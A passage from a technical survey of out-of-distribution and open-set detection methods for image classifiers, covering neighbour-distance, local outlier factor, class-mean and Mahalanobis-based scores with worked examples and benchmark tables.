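Júnior and colleagues reported that OSNN significantly outperformed earlier methods on several public benchmarks with different mixes of known and unknown classes. A later section describes a test of OSNN on photographs from unknown cameras.

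### Where the ratio fails

The ratio measures ambiguity between classes, so thresholding it rejects familiar inputs near a class border. An input 0.09 units from one class and 0.10 from another has a ratio of 0.9, even though it is very close to both. An input 9 units from one and 10 from the other has the same ratio.

OSNN also accepts an unknown class that lies beside one known class and far from the rest. Suppose a third class forms a cross centred at (6, 0), with its other four points one unit from the centre. The ratios of its five members range from 0.33 to 0.5, so OSNN labels all of them as class B at either threshold. Each is at least two units from the nearest training point, twice the spacing within the known classes, but the ratios are still low because class A is much further away.

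A single wrong label can change the ratio greatly. If the training point (2, 1) were mislabelled A, P would be 0.5 units from both classes, and its ratio would rise from 0.16 to 1.

The Trust Score, one of the scores tested in *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026), inverts the ratio. It divides the distance to the nearest point outside the class that the network predicts by the distance to the nearest point inside it. When the prediction agrees with the nearest neighbour, the Trust Score is $1/\rho$ and orders inputs the same way. When they disagree, it falls below 1, which has no equivalent in OSNN. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) gives an example of such a disagreement, in which a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 classified an 8 as a 3, although the 8's features were closer to those of the 2s.

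### Distance to the k-th neighbour

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied the absolute rule to the features of a trained network. The detector scales every feature vector to length 1 and stores the vectors of the training images. The unfamiliarity score of a new image is the distance from its scaled vector to the $k$-th nearest stored one. The network still classifies the images, and the detector doesn't use the class labels.

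With raw coordinates and $k = 1$, the scores in the example are 0.5 for P, 7 for Q and 1 for R. Every training point is exactly one unit from its nearest neighbour, and using that distance as the cut-off accepts P and R but rejects Q. The next table shows how the result changes with $k$. For each $k$, the cut-off is the largest distance from any training point to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other nine.

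| k | P | Q | R | Cut-off | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 7.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | P and R |
| 3 | 1.12 | 8.06 | 2.00 | 1.41 | P |
| 5 | 1.50 | 9.00 | 2.24 | 4.00 | P and R |

At $k = 3$ the detector also rejects R, because R has only two close neighbours. At $k = 5$ it accepts R again. Each training point has only four others in its class, so its fifth neighbour belongs to the other class, and the cut-off becomes too high to be useful. The same can happen to a rare class with fewer than $k$ training examples.

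A larger $k$ protects against stray training points. If Q were in the training set, another input at the same place would have a distance of 0 at $k = 1$ but 7 at $k = 2$. Label errors have no direct effect on the score, though they can affect the features the network learns.

*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) likewise sets the cut-off from the $k$-th neighbour distances within a reference set. A point must not count as its own neighbour, because every distance at $k = 1$ would then be zero and the detector would reject P.

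### Why the features need scaling

Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 can matter more than the choice of detector. Sun and colleagues found that scaling reduced the FPR95 on ImageNet from about 99% to 38%. Familiar images tend to have longer feature vectors, so two similar images can be far apart without scaling. For example, two vectors of length 20 at an angle of 30 degrees are 10.4 apart, while vectors of length 5 and 10 at 60 degrees are 8.7 apart. After scaling, the distances are 0.52 and 1.00, so the pair with the smaller angle is now closer.

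Scaling also discards the length of each feature vector. In the worked example, it moves Q to (1, 0), where it also moves three of class B's training points, so Q's distance becomes zero. R has no direction, so it can't be scaled. Pearce and colleagues found that unfamiliar images often produce weak features, and a detector that compares only directions can't use this.

Papers that report results for "kNN" do not all compute the same score. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the cosine distance to the $k$-th neighbour. This gives the same ranking as Sun and colleagues' score, because the squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. *Catalyst* (2026) describes the average distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours. In Sun and colleagues' tests, averaging made little difference, but the formula in *Catalyst* also omits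 the scaling step, which could make a large difference.

The units of each column matter here, as they do for the one-class SVM. If the example's first coordinate is in metres instead of centimetres, Q's distance falls from 7 to 0.07, well below P's 0.5. OSNN's ratio stays at 0.64 for Q but rises to almost 1 for P.

### Sparse classes and the local outlier factor

A single distance cut-off treats dense and sparse classes alike. If the training data also contained a class whose members lay five units apart, a cut-off of 1 would reject new members of that class, while a cut-off of 5 would accept them along with anything within five units of class B.

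The local outlier factor (LOF), which Markus Breunig and colleagues proposed in 2000, instead compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbours. It first defines a reachability distance from $x$ to a neighbour $b$,

$$\text{reach}_k(x, b) = \max\left(d(x, b), \; d_k(b)\right)$$

where $d_k(b)$ is the distance from $b$ to its own $k$-th neighbour. The maximum keeps very small distances from distorting the result. The local density at $x$ is 1 divided by the average reachability distance to its $k$ nearest neighbours, and the LOF is the average density at those neighbours divided by the density at $x$. A value near 1 means that $x$ lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours' surroundings, and a much higher value marks an outlier.

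With $k = 3$ and ties included, the LOF is 1.00 for P, 1.27 for R and 5.95 for Q. The highest value for a training point is 1.11, so LOF separates all three correctly if R belongs to a new class. Multiplying all coordinates by five would leave these values unchanged, so a sparse class is not at a disadvantage. But there is no universal cut-off, because a point with a LOF of 1.1 can be an outlier in one dataset and ordinary in another.

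### The original experiments

Sun and colleagues tested neighbour distance with $k = 50$ on CIFAR-10 and $k = 1{,}000$ on ImageNet. They compared standard training, which only rewards correct classification, with supervised contrastive training, which pulls the features of each class together and pushes different classes apart. The table gives averages over five unfamiliar datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Mahalanobis distance, the main competitor, measures how far an input is from a class average in units of the data's spread.

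| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | ImageNet FPR95 | ImageNet AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Softmax confidence | 57.7% | 0.909 | 67.0% | 0.820 |
| Standard | Energy | 38.0% | 0.931 | 58.4% | 0.862 |
| Standard | Mahalanobis distance | 37.9% | 0.865 | 87.4% | 0.555 |
| Standard | Neighbour distance | 29.2% | 0.946 | 54.7% | 0.844 |
| Contrastive | Mahalanobis distance | 16.5% | 0.972 | 63.2% | 0.801 |
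| Contrastive | Neighbour distance | 11.1% | 0.979 | 38.5% | 0.909 |

With standard training on CIFAR-10, neighbour distance had the lowest average FPR95 because it avoided very bad results, although it wasn't the best method on any single dataset. Mahalanobis distance did better than neighbour distance on three of the five datasets but accepted 68% and 84% of the unfamiliar images in the other two, where energy did best. On ImageNet, neighbour distance had a lower average FPR95 than energy only because of textures, where it accepted 11% of the images and energy accepted 54%. Energy had the lower FPR95 on the other three datasets and the higher average AUROC.

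Contrastive training lowered the FPR95 of neighbour distance by 18 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 16 on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues didn't report energy for the contrastive networks, so their results don't show how much of neighbour distance's lead over energy comes from the features. In *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) computed both scores on the same networks, and their results for neighbour distance nearly match those of Sun and colleagues' contrastive networks. Energy had an FPR95 of 10.0% on CIFAR-10, against 10.7% for neighbour distance. On the four unfamiliar datasets that Sun and colleagues used for ImageNet, energy averaged 39.6% and neighbour distance 39.5%. With good features, the two scores were practically equal on average, although neighbour distance remained much better on textures.

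Sun and colleagues also ran several older anomaly detectors on the contrastive features for CIFAR-10.

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance | 11.1% | 0.979 |
| Local outlier factor | 40.1% | 0.935 |
| One-class SVM | 52.3% | 0.652 |
| Isolation forest | 65.5% | 0.770 |

All the detectors used the same features, so the differences come from the detectors and their settings. LOF's correction for density did not help here, perhaps because contrastive training already makes the classes similarly compact. The one-class SVM's result may be due more to its kernel than to the method itself. Its $\gamma$ was 1/512, and if the vectors had length 1, no squared distance could exceed 4, so every similarity would lie between 0.992 and 1. As the example showed, such a wide kernel ranks inputs by little more than their distance from a single centre, which poorly describes ten separate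 classes.

### Neighbour distance as a density estimate

Sun and colleagues justify the score as an estimate of how densely the familiar data fill each region. If the $k$-th neighbour of $z$ is at distance $r_k(z)$, then a ball of that radius contains $k$ of the $n$ stored vectors. Vectors of length 1 with $m$ entries lie on a sphere whose surface has $m - 1$ dimensions, so the estimated density is

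$$\hat{p}(z) = \frac{k}{c \, n \, r_k(z)^{m-1}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. A small distance means a high density. Sun and colleagues prove that a cut-off on the distance is equivalent to a cut-off on the estimated probability that the input is familiar, if unfamiliar inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions.

Near-OOD inputs probably violate this assumption because they lie close to the familiar data. The estimate is also unreliable when the features have many dimensions. The bound on its error includes the term $(k/n)^{1/(m-1)}$, which is 0.987 for CIFAR-10 with $k = 50$, $n = 50{,}000$ and $m = 512$. Halving this term would take $2^{511}$ times as many images at the same $k$. Real features probably vary in far fewer than 511 directions, which would make the estimate better than the bound suggests, but the theorem alone does not guarantee the good results.

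With these values of $k$, the score also seems less local than its name implies. ImageNet has about 1,281 training images per class, so the 1,000th neighbour lies near the far edge of a typical class. If most of the neighbours belong to one class, the score roughly measures the input's distance from that class as a whole.

### Storage and search

A neighbour detector must store a feature vector for every training image. For ImageNet, that is 1,281,167 vectors of 2,048 entries each, or about 20 GiB at eight bytes per entry. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) measured the same storage and a search time of 15.6 milliseconds per image with Faiss, a library for nearest-neighbour search. Storing each entry in two bytes, as *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* does, would reduce this to about 5 GiB.

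The simplest remedy is to store fewer vectors. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of the ImageNet vectors and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, the FPR95 of the contrastive network rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%. The total time per image fell from 10.5 to 7.0 milliseconds, the same as for softmax confidence. The sample had about 13 images per class, but random sampling could miss a rare class, as an isolation forest's subsamples can.

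Another option is to reduce the vectors' dimension before comparing them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025), which detects questions that a document collection cannot answer, projects 768-dimensional text vectors onto a few selected directions. Some of its detectors also use a fixed radius instead of the $k$-th neighbour and reject a question if no document lies within that radius.

Approximate search avoids comparing the input with every stored vector. A common method, HNSW, links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows the links towards the input. It can miss a true neighbour and return a more distant one, which makes the input look less familiar than it is. Developers should therefore set the cut-off with the same search method they use in deployment. Another step is often slower than the search. In *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025), computing the features of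 one image with a large pretrained network took about 0.05 seconds on a laptop processor, most of the total time.

### Recent improvements

Liu, Wu and colleagues attribute some errors to stored training vectors that are far from the overall average, which can be closer to near-OOD images than to familiar ones. They clip each entry of the stored vectors to a band around that entry's average and leave the new image's vector unchanged. For neighbour distance, this lowered the FPR95 on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, by 5.65 percentage points from 30.4%. But clipping can also move training points away from familiar inputs. If the band for the example's first coordinate ended at 2, the training point (3, 0) would move to (2, 0), and a familiar input at (3.2, 0) would be 1.2 units from its nearest neighbour instead of 0.2.

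Their best detector applies the clipping to NNGuide, an earlier method that combines neighbour distance with a score from the classifier's output. On ImageNet, the average FPR95 over five datasets was 38.9% for neighbour distance, 27.9% for NNGuide and 25.3% for NNGuide with clipping, so adding the classifier's output helped far more than clipping. But it made detection of textures worse, with an FPR95 of 15.6% for neighbour distance and 24.7% for NNGuide without clipping.

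*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* replaces the stored training set with 2,048 selected examples. The method maps the scaled features with a Gaussian kernel, finds the main directions in which familiar data vary, and scores an image by how badly those directions reconstruct it. This takes 0.2 milliseconds and 83 MiB. On a standard ImageNet network, the average FPR95 was 38.2%, compared with 54.0% for neighbour distance. Most of the gain depends on choosing examples about which the classifier is least certain, since the FPR95 was 49.9% with randomly chosen examples.

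*OODD* (2025) also updates its memory during use. It keeps half of the familiar features and a queue of features from test inputs that look unfamiliar, up to 2,048 for ImageNet, and compares new inputs with both. This can help when similar unfamiliar inputs keep arriving. But it also makes each score depend on earlier inputs, so a familiar image queued by mistake could make similar images look unfamiliar.

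The ranking of neighbour distance and Mahalanobis distance also varies between studies. Sun and colleagues tested both on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, and found an average FPR95 of 38% for neighbour distance and 63% for Mahalanobis distance. *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports 57% for neighbour distance and 43% for Mahalanobis distance, using the same architecture and the same four unfamiliar datasets. Both networks had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so the reversal probably comes from other differences in their training or from how each team computed the scores.

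## Nearest class means and Mahalanobis distance

With a large enough $k$, neighbour distance roughly measures how far an input lies from a class as a whole. A nearest class mean (NCM) classifier measures this directly. It stores one vector per class, the average $\mu_c$ of the class's training features, and gives an input the class with the closest average. In the formulas below, $x$ stands for the input's feature vector:

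$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_c \, d(x, \mu_c), \quad \text{rejecting } x \text{ as unknown if } \min_c d(x, \mu_c) > \tau$$

For ImageNet, the classifier stores 1,000 vectors instead of nearly 1.3 million. The distance $d$ is usually the Euclidean distance or the cosine distance, which is $1 - \cos\theta$ for two vectors at an angle $\theta$.

In the worked example, the class means are the centres of the two crosses, (−2, 0) and (2, 0).

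| Point | Distance to A's mean | Distance to B's mean | Cosine distance to nearest mean | Softmax probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.03 | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.9997 |
| Q | 12 | 8 | 0 | ≈ 1 |
| R | 2 | 2 | undefined | 0.5 |

No training point lies more than one unit from its class mean. With a cut-off of 1, Euclidean NCM accepts P and rejects Q and R. Cosine distance gives a worse result because it ignores the length of the feature vector. Q points in the same direction as class B's mean, so its cosine distance is zero. The largest cosine distance of any training point is 0.11, so the detector accepts Q.

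### What softmax discards

NCM and the softmax classifier from the earlier section choose the same class for every point in the example, yet NCM rejects Q and the softmax classifier is surest of it. The reason becomes clear if the logits are built from the distances. Let each logit be minus half the squared distance to the class mean, and expand the square:

$$z_c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \mu_c \rVert^2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2 + \mu_c \cdot x - \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$$

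The first term, $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x \rVert^2$, is the same for every class. Softmax therefore has the factor $e^{-\lVert x \rVert^2/2}$ in its numerator and in every term of its denominator, and the factor cancels:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{\mu_c \cdot x - \lVert \mu_c \rVert^2/2}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j \cdot x - \lVert \mu_j \rVert^2/2}}$$

This leaves an ordinary linear classifier with weights $\mu_c$ and constants $-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \mu_c \rVert^2$. It still predicts the class with the nearest mean, but its probabilities no longer indicate how far $x$ is from all of the means. For the two class means in the example, the logits differ by $4x_1$, which gives the classifier $1/(1 + e^{-4x_1})$ from the softmax section.

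| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits for A and B from the distances | −8.125, −0.125 | −72, −32 | −2, −2 |
| Shared term | −2.125 | −50 | 0 |
| Logits without the shared term | −6, 2 | −22, 18 | −2, −2 |

Q has the lowest maximum logit of the three points (−32) with the shared term and the highest (18) without it. The maximum logit and energy scores would therefore work well on the logits that include the shared term, but ordinary training does not favor these over the logits without it.

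Applying softmax to the distances reintroduces the fault. With negative squared distances as logits, the class logits differ by 80 for Q and 16 for P, so the softmax confidence for Q is even higher than before. With unsquared negative distances, the probability of class B is 0.97 for P and 0.98 for Q. A detector therefore has to threshold the distance itself rather than class probabilities computed from it.

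### The Mahalanobis score

Euclidean distance treats every direction alike, although features often vary much more in some directions than in others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced it with the Mahalanobis distance. Their method computes the mean of each class and one covariance matrix for all $C$ classes from the $N$ training examples:

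$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{c=1}^{C} \sum_{i:\, y_i = c} (x_i - \mu_c)(x_i - \mu_c)^\top$$

The covariance matrix describes how the examples spread around their own class means. The unfamiliarity score is the squared distance to the nearest mean in units of that spread:

$$M(x) = \min_c \, (x - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu_c)$$

In the example, $\Sigma$ is 0.4 times the identity matrix, because the crosses spread equally in both directions. Each squared Mahalanobis distance is therefore 2.5 times the squared Euclidean distance, which gives 0.625 for P, 160 for Q and 10 for R. The highest value for a training point is 2.5, so the decisions are the same as with Euclidean distance.

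If the first coordinate is measured in metres instead of centimetres, Euclidean NCM accepts Q, as the one-class SVM did. But the Mahalanobis distances do not change, because the covariance is rescaled along with the coordinate.

Lee and colleagues justified the score with the link between distances and softmax. If the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and all classes have the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives a softmax classifier with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$. The derivation is the same as above, and the term that cancels is $-\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* traces the idea to linear discriminant analysis, a classical method that makes the same assumptions.

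A softmax classifier does not imply that the classes are Gaussian. Gaussian classes do lead to one, but so do many other distributions, because multiplying the density of every class by the same function of $x$ leaves the class probabilities unchanged.

Lee and colleagues found that choosing the class with the smallest Mahalanobis distance was about as accurate as softmax on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. They present this as evidence for the assumption, as does the survey. However, classification depends only on differences between classes, which softmax keeps. The result therefore provides little evidence about the shared term, which is needed to detect an input like Q.

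### How much the distance contributed

Lee and colleagues added two techniques to the basic score. One changes the input slightly, as ODIN does, but moves it toward the nearest class mean. The other computes a Mahalanobis score at several layers and combines the scores with logistic regression. The table shows their results for a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar data.

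| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 67.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 13.5% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis | 45.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis, changed input | 7.7% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 8.6% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis, both | 3.6% | 0.991 |

The basic score beat softmax confidence but did much worse than ODIN. Most of the improvement came from the additions, which Lee and colleagues tuned on 1,000 familiar images and 1,000 images from the unfamiliar dataset used in the test. When the method uses several layers, it is partly a supervised detector, because logistic regression learns which layers separate those two datasets.

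Lee and colleagues repeated the test, tuning on familiar images altered to fool the classifier instead of on unfamiliar images. The FPR95 for house numbers rose from 3.6% to 24.2% on the CIFAR-10 network, and from 8.1% to 58.1% on a CIFAR-100 network of the same type. ODIN tuned on unfamiliar data did better in both cases, with FPR95s of 13.5% and 37.3%, although they say that their method tuned in this way still outperforms it.

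Later researchers mostly use the basic score on the last layer's features. Sections below cover NCM's results on photographs from unknown cameras, and comparisons of Mahalanobis distance with other detectors on ImageNet and on the internal states of language models.

Class means also make it easy to add a class once someone has labelled a few unfamiliar inputs. The developer computes the new class's mean, updates the shared covariance and leaves the network unchanged. Lee and colleagues tested this with a network trained on half of the CIFAR-100 classes. After adding the other half, they plotted accuracy on the old classes against accuracy on the new ones. The area under the curve was 40.0% with Mahalanobis distance, 32.9% with Euclidean distance and 32.7% with a softmax layer retrained on a small memory of old examples.

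### Classes with several clusters

A mean describes a class well only if the class forms one roughly round cluster. If the example's ten training points all belonged to one class, their mean would be R, which lies in the gap between the two crosses. The detector would treat R as the most typical input, as a one-class SVM with a very wide kernel does.

Cao, Luo and Klabjan (2020), in *Open-Set Recognition with Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, allow several centres per class. Their network learns features from which it can rebuild the input, and it groups each class into a chosen number of clusters. To choose the number, they train on one class alone with one cluster, then two, then three, and stop when the fit hardly improves. For a class made up of the digits 0 and 2, adding a second cluster reduced the loss by 0.86, and adding a third reduced it by only 0.22.

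They tested two rejection rules. One puts a threshold on the distance to the nearest centre. The other uses the ratio

$$U(x) = \frac{\text{distance to the nearest centre}}{\text{average distance to all the other centres}}$$

which is high in the gaps between centres. In the original example with two classes, $U$ is 0.12 for P, 0.67 for Q and 1 for R. This is close to the ratio in open-set nearest neighbours, and it has the same weakness with inputs like Q.

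On the digits, with 0 and 2 as one class and 1 and 3 as the other, the ratio rule had an F1 score 19.9% higher on average than a distance threshold on CROSR, an earlier open-set network. The comparison changed both the features and the rule. The thresholds were also tuned on samples from the unknown classes used in the test, so the scores are probably higher than a developer without such samples could expect.

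### Too few examples for a covariance

The Mahalanobis distance requires the inverse of a covariance matrix. For 512 features, this matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and the 500 training images in a CIFAR-100 class are too few to make it invertible. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) gives this shortage of examples as the reason for using one covariance matrix for all classes.

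Even pooling the classes may not provide enough data to estimate the covariance matrix well. If the features are Gaussian, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of the training examples from their own class means is 512, the number of features. For new familiar inputs it is about $512 \times n/(n - 513)$, where $n$ is the number of examples minus the number of classes. This is about 517 when $n = 50{,}000$ but about 1,050 when $n = 1{,}000$, because the inverse covariance matrix exaggerates distances along directions in which the training examples happened to vary little. With $n = 1{,}000$, a cut-off based on the training distances would reject practically every new familiar input.

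Setting the cut-off on held-out inputs corrects the false-alarm rate, but it does not improve the covariance estimate in the directions where it is poor. Still, when Lee and colleagues tested smaller CIFAR-10 training sets, their full method lost less performance than softmax confidence and ODIN did, so scores based on the classifier's output are not necessarily better when training data are scarce.

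### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance adds up deviations in every direction, including directions unrelated to the classes, which can hide the deviations that matter for near-OOD inputs. Suppose each point in the example had 500 further coordinates that vary in the same way for all inputs. Together they would add about 500 to every squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 32. In the original two coordinates, R's squared distance exceeds P's by only 9.4. A random input in R's position would then have a larger distance than one in P's position about 58% of the time, barely better than chance.

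*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced relative Mahalanobis distance to correct this. The method fits an additional Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring the class labels, and subtracts the distance from it:

$$M_{\text{rel}}(x) = \min_c \, (x - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x - \mu_c) - (x - \mu_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (x - \mu_0)$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of the whole training set. The score is low when an input fits one of the classes much better than it fits the training data in general. The 500 extra coordinates contribute the same amount to both distances, so they cancel.

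The subtraction can also remove useful information. In the example, the second coordinate varies as much within each class as in the whole dataset, so its contribution to the score cancels too. The next table adds a fourth test point, (2, 5), which lies four units above the nearest training point.

| Point | Mahalanobis | Distance to the whole dataset | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 1.5 | −0.9 |
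| Q | 160 | 22.7 | 137.3 |
| R | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (2, 5) | 62.5 | 63.4 | −0.9 |
| Highest training value | 2.5 | | 2.3 |

The relative score still rejects Q and R, but it gives (2, 5) the same score as the centre of class B, whereas the plain score easily rejects that point. The relative score is therefore better suited to new classes that differ from the known ones in the directions that separate classes, and it may miss inputs that are unusual in other ways. *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that the relative score becomes less effective in high dimensions, where correlations between features are hard to estimate.

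### Mahalanobis++ and the length of the features

Mahalanobis distance works very well with some networks and badly with others that are just as accurate. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, traced much of this variation to the lengths of the feature vectors. If the 1,000 classes were Gaussian with the same covariance, the lengths within each class would be nearly constant. In SwinV2-B, an image network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet, the lengths varied far more, within and between classes.

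This causes errors because the same covariance is used for both long and short vectors. Suppose the features of one class have length 5 and those of another have length 20, and both typically deviate from their average direction by 10 degrees. Their spreads perpendicular to that direction are 0.87 and 3.47, and the pooled spread is 2.53. An unfamiliar vector of length 5, at 30 degrees from the first class's direction, lies 2.5 units to the side, or about one pooled spread. A familiar member of the second class at 20 degrees lies 6.8 units to the side, or 2.7 pooled spreads. The unfamiliar vector therefore looks much more familiar than the familiar one, although its angle is larger.

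Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the distances:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}$$

Both classes now have a sideways spread of 0.17. The unfamiliar vector is 2.9 spreads away and the familiar one is 2.0 spreads away, so the two are ranked correctly.

Müller and Hein found the predicted pattern in SwinV2-B. Inputs with short feature vectors got low unfamiliarity scores whether they were familiar or not. Lengthening the vectors of unfamiliar images made the images easier to detect, and shortening the vectors made them harder to detect. The same effect explains why the original score often accepts plain black or single-colour images, which produce weak features. On 17 kinds of simple artificial image, the original score accepted at least 10% of the images for 5, 10 or 14 kinds, depending on which of three networks computed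 the features, but after scaling it did so for none of the kinds.

They then tested 44 ImageNet networks on five unfamiliar datasets. Scaling reduced the average FPR95 of the ordinary Mahalanobis score from 42.5% to 34.9% and improved it for all but three networks. About one percentage point of the average reduction came from a single network, whose FPR95 fell from 95.5% to 44.5%. Scaling also reduced the FPR95 of relative Mahalanobis distance, from 41.8% to 38.9%. On eight CIFAR-100 networks, the FPR95 of the ordinary score fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

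The next table gives the FPR95 for each dataset, averaged over the three networks for which Müller and Hein report per-dataset results in their main comparison. SSB-hard and NINCO contain photographs of new object classes, and OpenImage-O is a varied collection of photographs.

| Unfamiliar data | Mahalanobis | Relative | Mahalanobis++ | Relative, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 69.3% | 66.1% | 57.2% | 58.6% |
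| NINCO | 47.0% | 41.2% | 30.8% | 32.5% |
| Textures | 39.6% | 39.7% | 32.4% | 37.1% |
| OpenImage-O | 18.0% | 17.0% | 11.0% | 14.7% |
| iNaturalist | 3.5% | 3.8% | 2.0% | 3.4% |

Without scaling, subtracting the distance to the whole dataset helped on the two sets of new object classes but made almost no difference on textures and iNaturalist, as the example suggests. With scaling, the subtraction made the average worse on every dataset. Relative Mahalanobis distance may therefore have been partly correcting for an effect of feature length.

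Two of the three networks that scaling did not help were vision transformers trained with a particular combination of data augmentation and regularisation. Their feature lengths already roughly matched the Gaussian model, and scaling raised the smaller transformer's FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3%. In the worked example, Q is unusual only in its feature length. Scaling removes that difference, as it does for neighbour distance, so Mahalanobis++ accepts Q. A developer can compare the two versions without unfamiliar data by checking how much feature lengths vary between classes on held-back familiar inputs.

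### Training for compact classes

Scaling adapts the features of a finished network. Another approach trains the network so that class means describe its features well from the start. Hassen and Chan (2018), in *Learning a Neural-network-based Representation for Open Set Recognition*, point out that the usual training loss rewards only correct classification and doesn't require the features of a class to cluster around their mean.

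They raise this as an objection to OpenMax, Bendale and Boult's method for adding an "unknown" class to a trained network. OpenMax averages the logits of each class, fits a statistical distribution to the largest distances from that average, and uses it to move part of an input's logits to the unknown class. It therefore relies on distances that the network was not trained to make meaningful. Cao and colleagues also object to the fitted distribution because a few badly placed training examples can distort it. In their tests with four held-out classes, a simple distance threshold on CROSR's features gave better results than such a fit.

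Hassen and Chan's alternative loss, the ii-loss, is the average squared distance of the training examples from their class means, minus the squared distance between the two closest means:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \lVert \mu_c - x_i \rVert^2 \; - \; \min_{c \neq c'} \lVert \mu_c - \mu_{c'} \rVert^2$$

Using the two closest means prevents the network from lowering the loss by pushing one class far away while leaving two others close together. In the worked example, the loss is 0.8 − 16 = −15.2. Multiplying every coordinate by ten would lower it to −1,520 without separating the classes any better. Hassen and Chan prevent this with batch normalisation, which fixes the mean and variance of each feature during training.

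They tested the loss on handwritten digits and two malware collections, each time training on six classes and holding back the others as unknown. The score was always the squared distance to the nearest class mean, so only the features differed. The table gives the average AUROC over 30 runs.

| Dataset | Usual loss | ii-loss |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.928 | 0.959 |
| Windows malware | 0.914 | 0.939 |
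| Android malware | 0.776 | 0.856 |

The difference matters most for Android malware at low false-alarm rates. Over the part of the ROC curve with at most 10% false alarms, the usual loss reached an area of 0.007 and the ii-loss 0.030, where chance gives 0.005 and the maximum is 0.1. Making the classes compact reduced accuracy only slightly when no classes were held back, from 99.42% to 99.31% on the digits and from 93.10% to 92.68% on Android malware.

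Hassen and Chan set the cut-off for the final decision at the 99th percentile of the training distances, and found that one cut-off for all classes worked better than a separate one for each. *Informed Decision-Making through Advancements in Open Set Recognition and Unknown Sample Detection* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2024) used the same percentile with a different loss for separating classes and found that separate cut-offs worked better. Class size may explain part of the disagreement. Several of the Android classes had fewer than 60 samples, and three quarters of those were used for training. With 45 or fewer distances, the 99th percentile is practically the largest one, so a single unusual example determines the cut-off for its class.

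### Agreement between class means and the classifier

If class means and softmax outputs contain different information, a detector can check whether they agree. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to photographs of wild animals, training only a small classifier on features from BioCLIP-2, a large pretrained network for images of living things.

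Their detector first turns the distances to the class means into a probability distribution, by applying softmax to the inverse distances $1/d_c$. It then compares this distribution, $v$, with the classifier's softmax output, $p$:

$$\big(1 - \mathrm{JS}(v, p)\big)\left(1 - \frac{H(v)}{\log_2 n}\right)\left(1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log_2 n}\right)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. $H$ is the entropy in bits and $n$ is the number of classes. The score is high only if the two distributions are similar and both have low entropy. A low score marks an input as unfamiliar.

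The score must use inverse distances because they all approach zero far from the class means, which makes the distribution even. For Q, the distances of 12 and 8 give class B a probability of only 0.51, while the classifier is almost certain. The agreement score is 0.36 for P, 0.0002 for Q and 0 for R, so it separates all three correctly. If $v$ used minus half the squared distances instead, it would be identical to the classifier's output in the example, and comparing them would add no information.

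Huo and colleagues trained one classifier on ten groups of African animals and another on 18 groups of animals found in Sweden. The unknown animals included zebras, giraffes, gazelles and baboons. The researchers used an automatic detector to crop the photographs to the animal, and grouped near-duplicates so that the same scene would not appear in both training and test data. The table compares the agreement score with some of the eight alternatives they tested. ViM combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the familiar data, and PostMax adjusts the largest logit for feature length.

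| Score | African AUROC | African FPR95 | Swedish AUROC | Swedish FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.931 | 19.2% | 0.912 | 28.9% |
| OpenMax | 0.925 | 24.5% | 0.916 | 21.5% |
| ViM | 0.935 | 14.4% | 0.943 | 16.2% |
| NNGuide | 0.929 | 28.7% | 0.978 | 8.8% |
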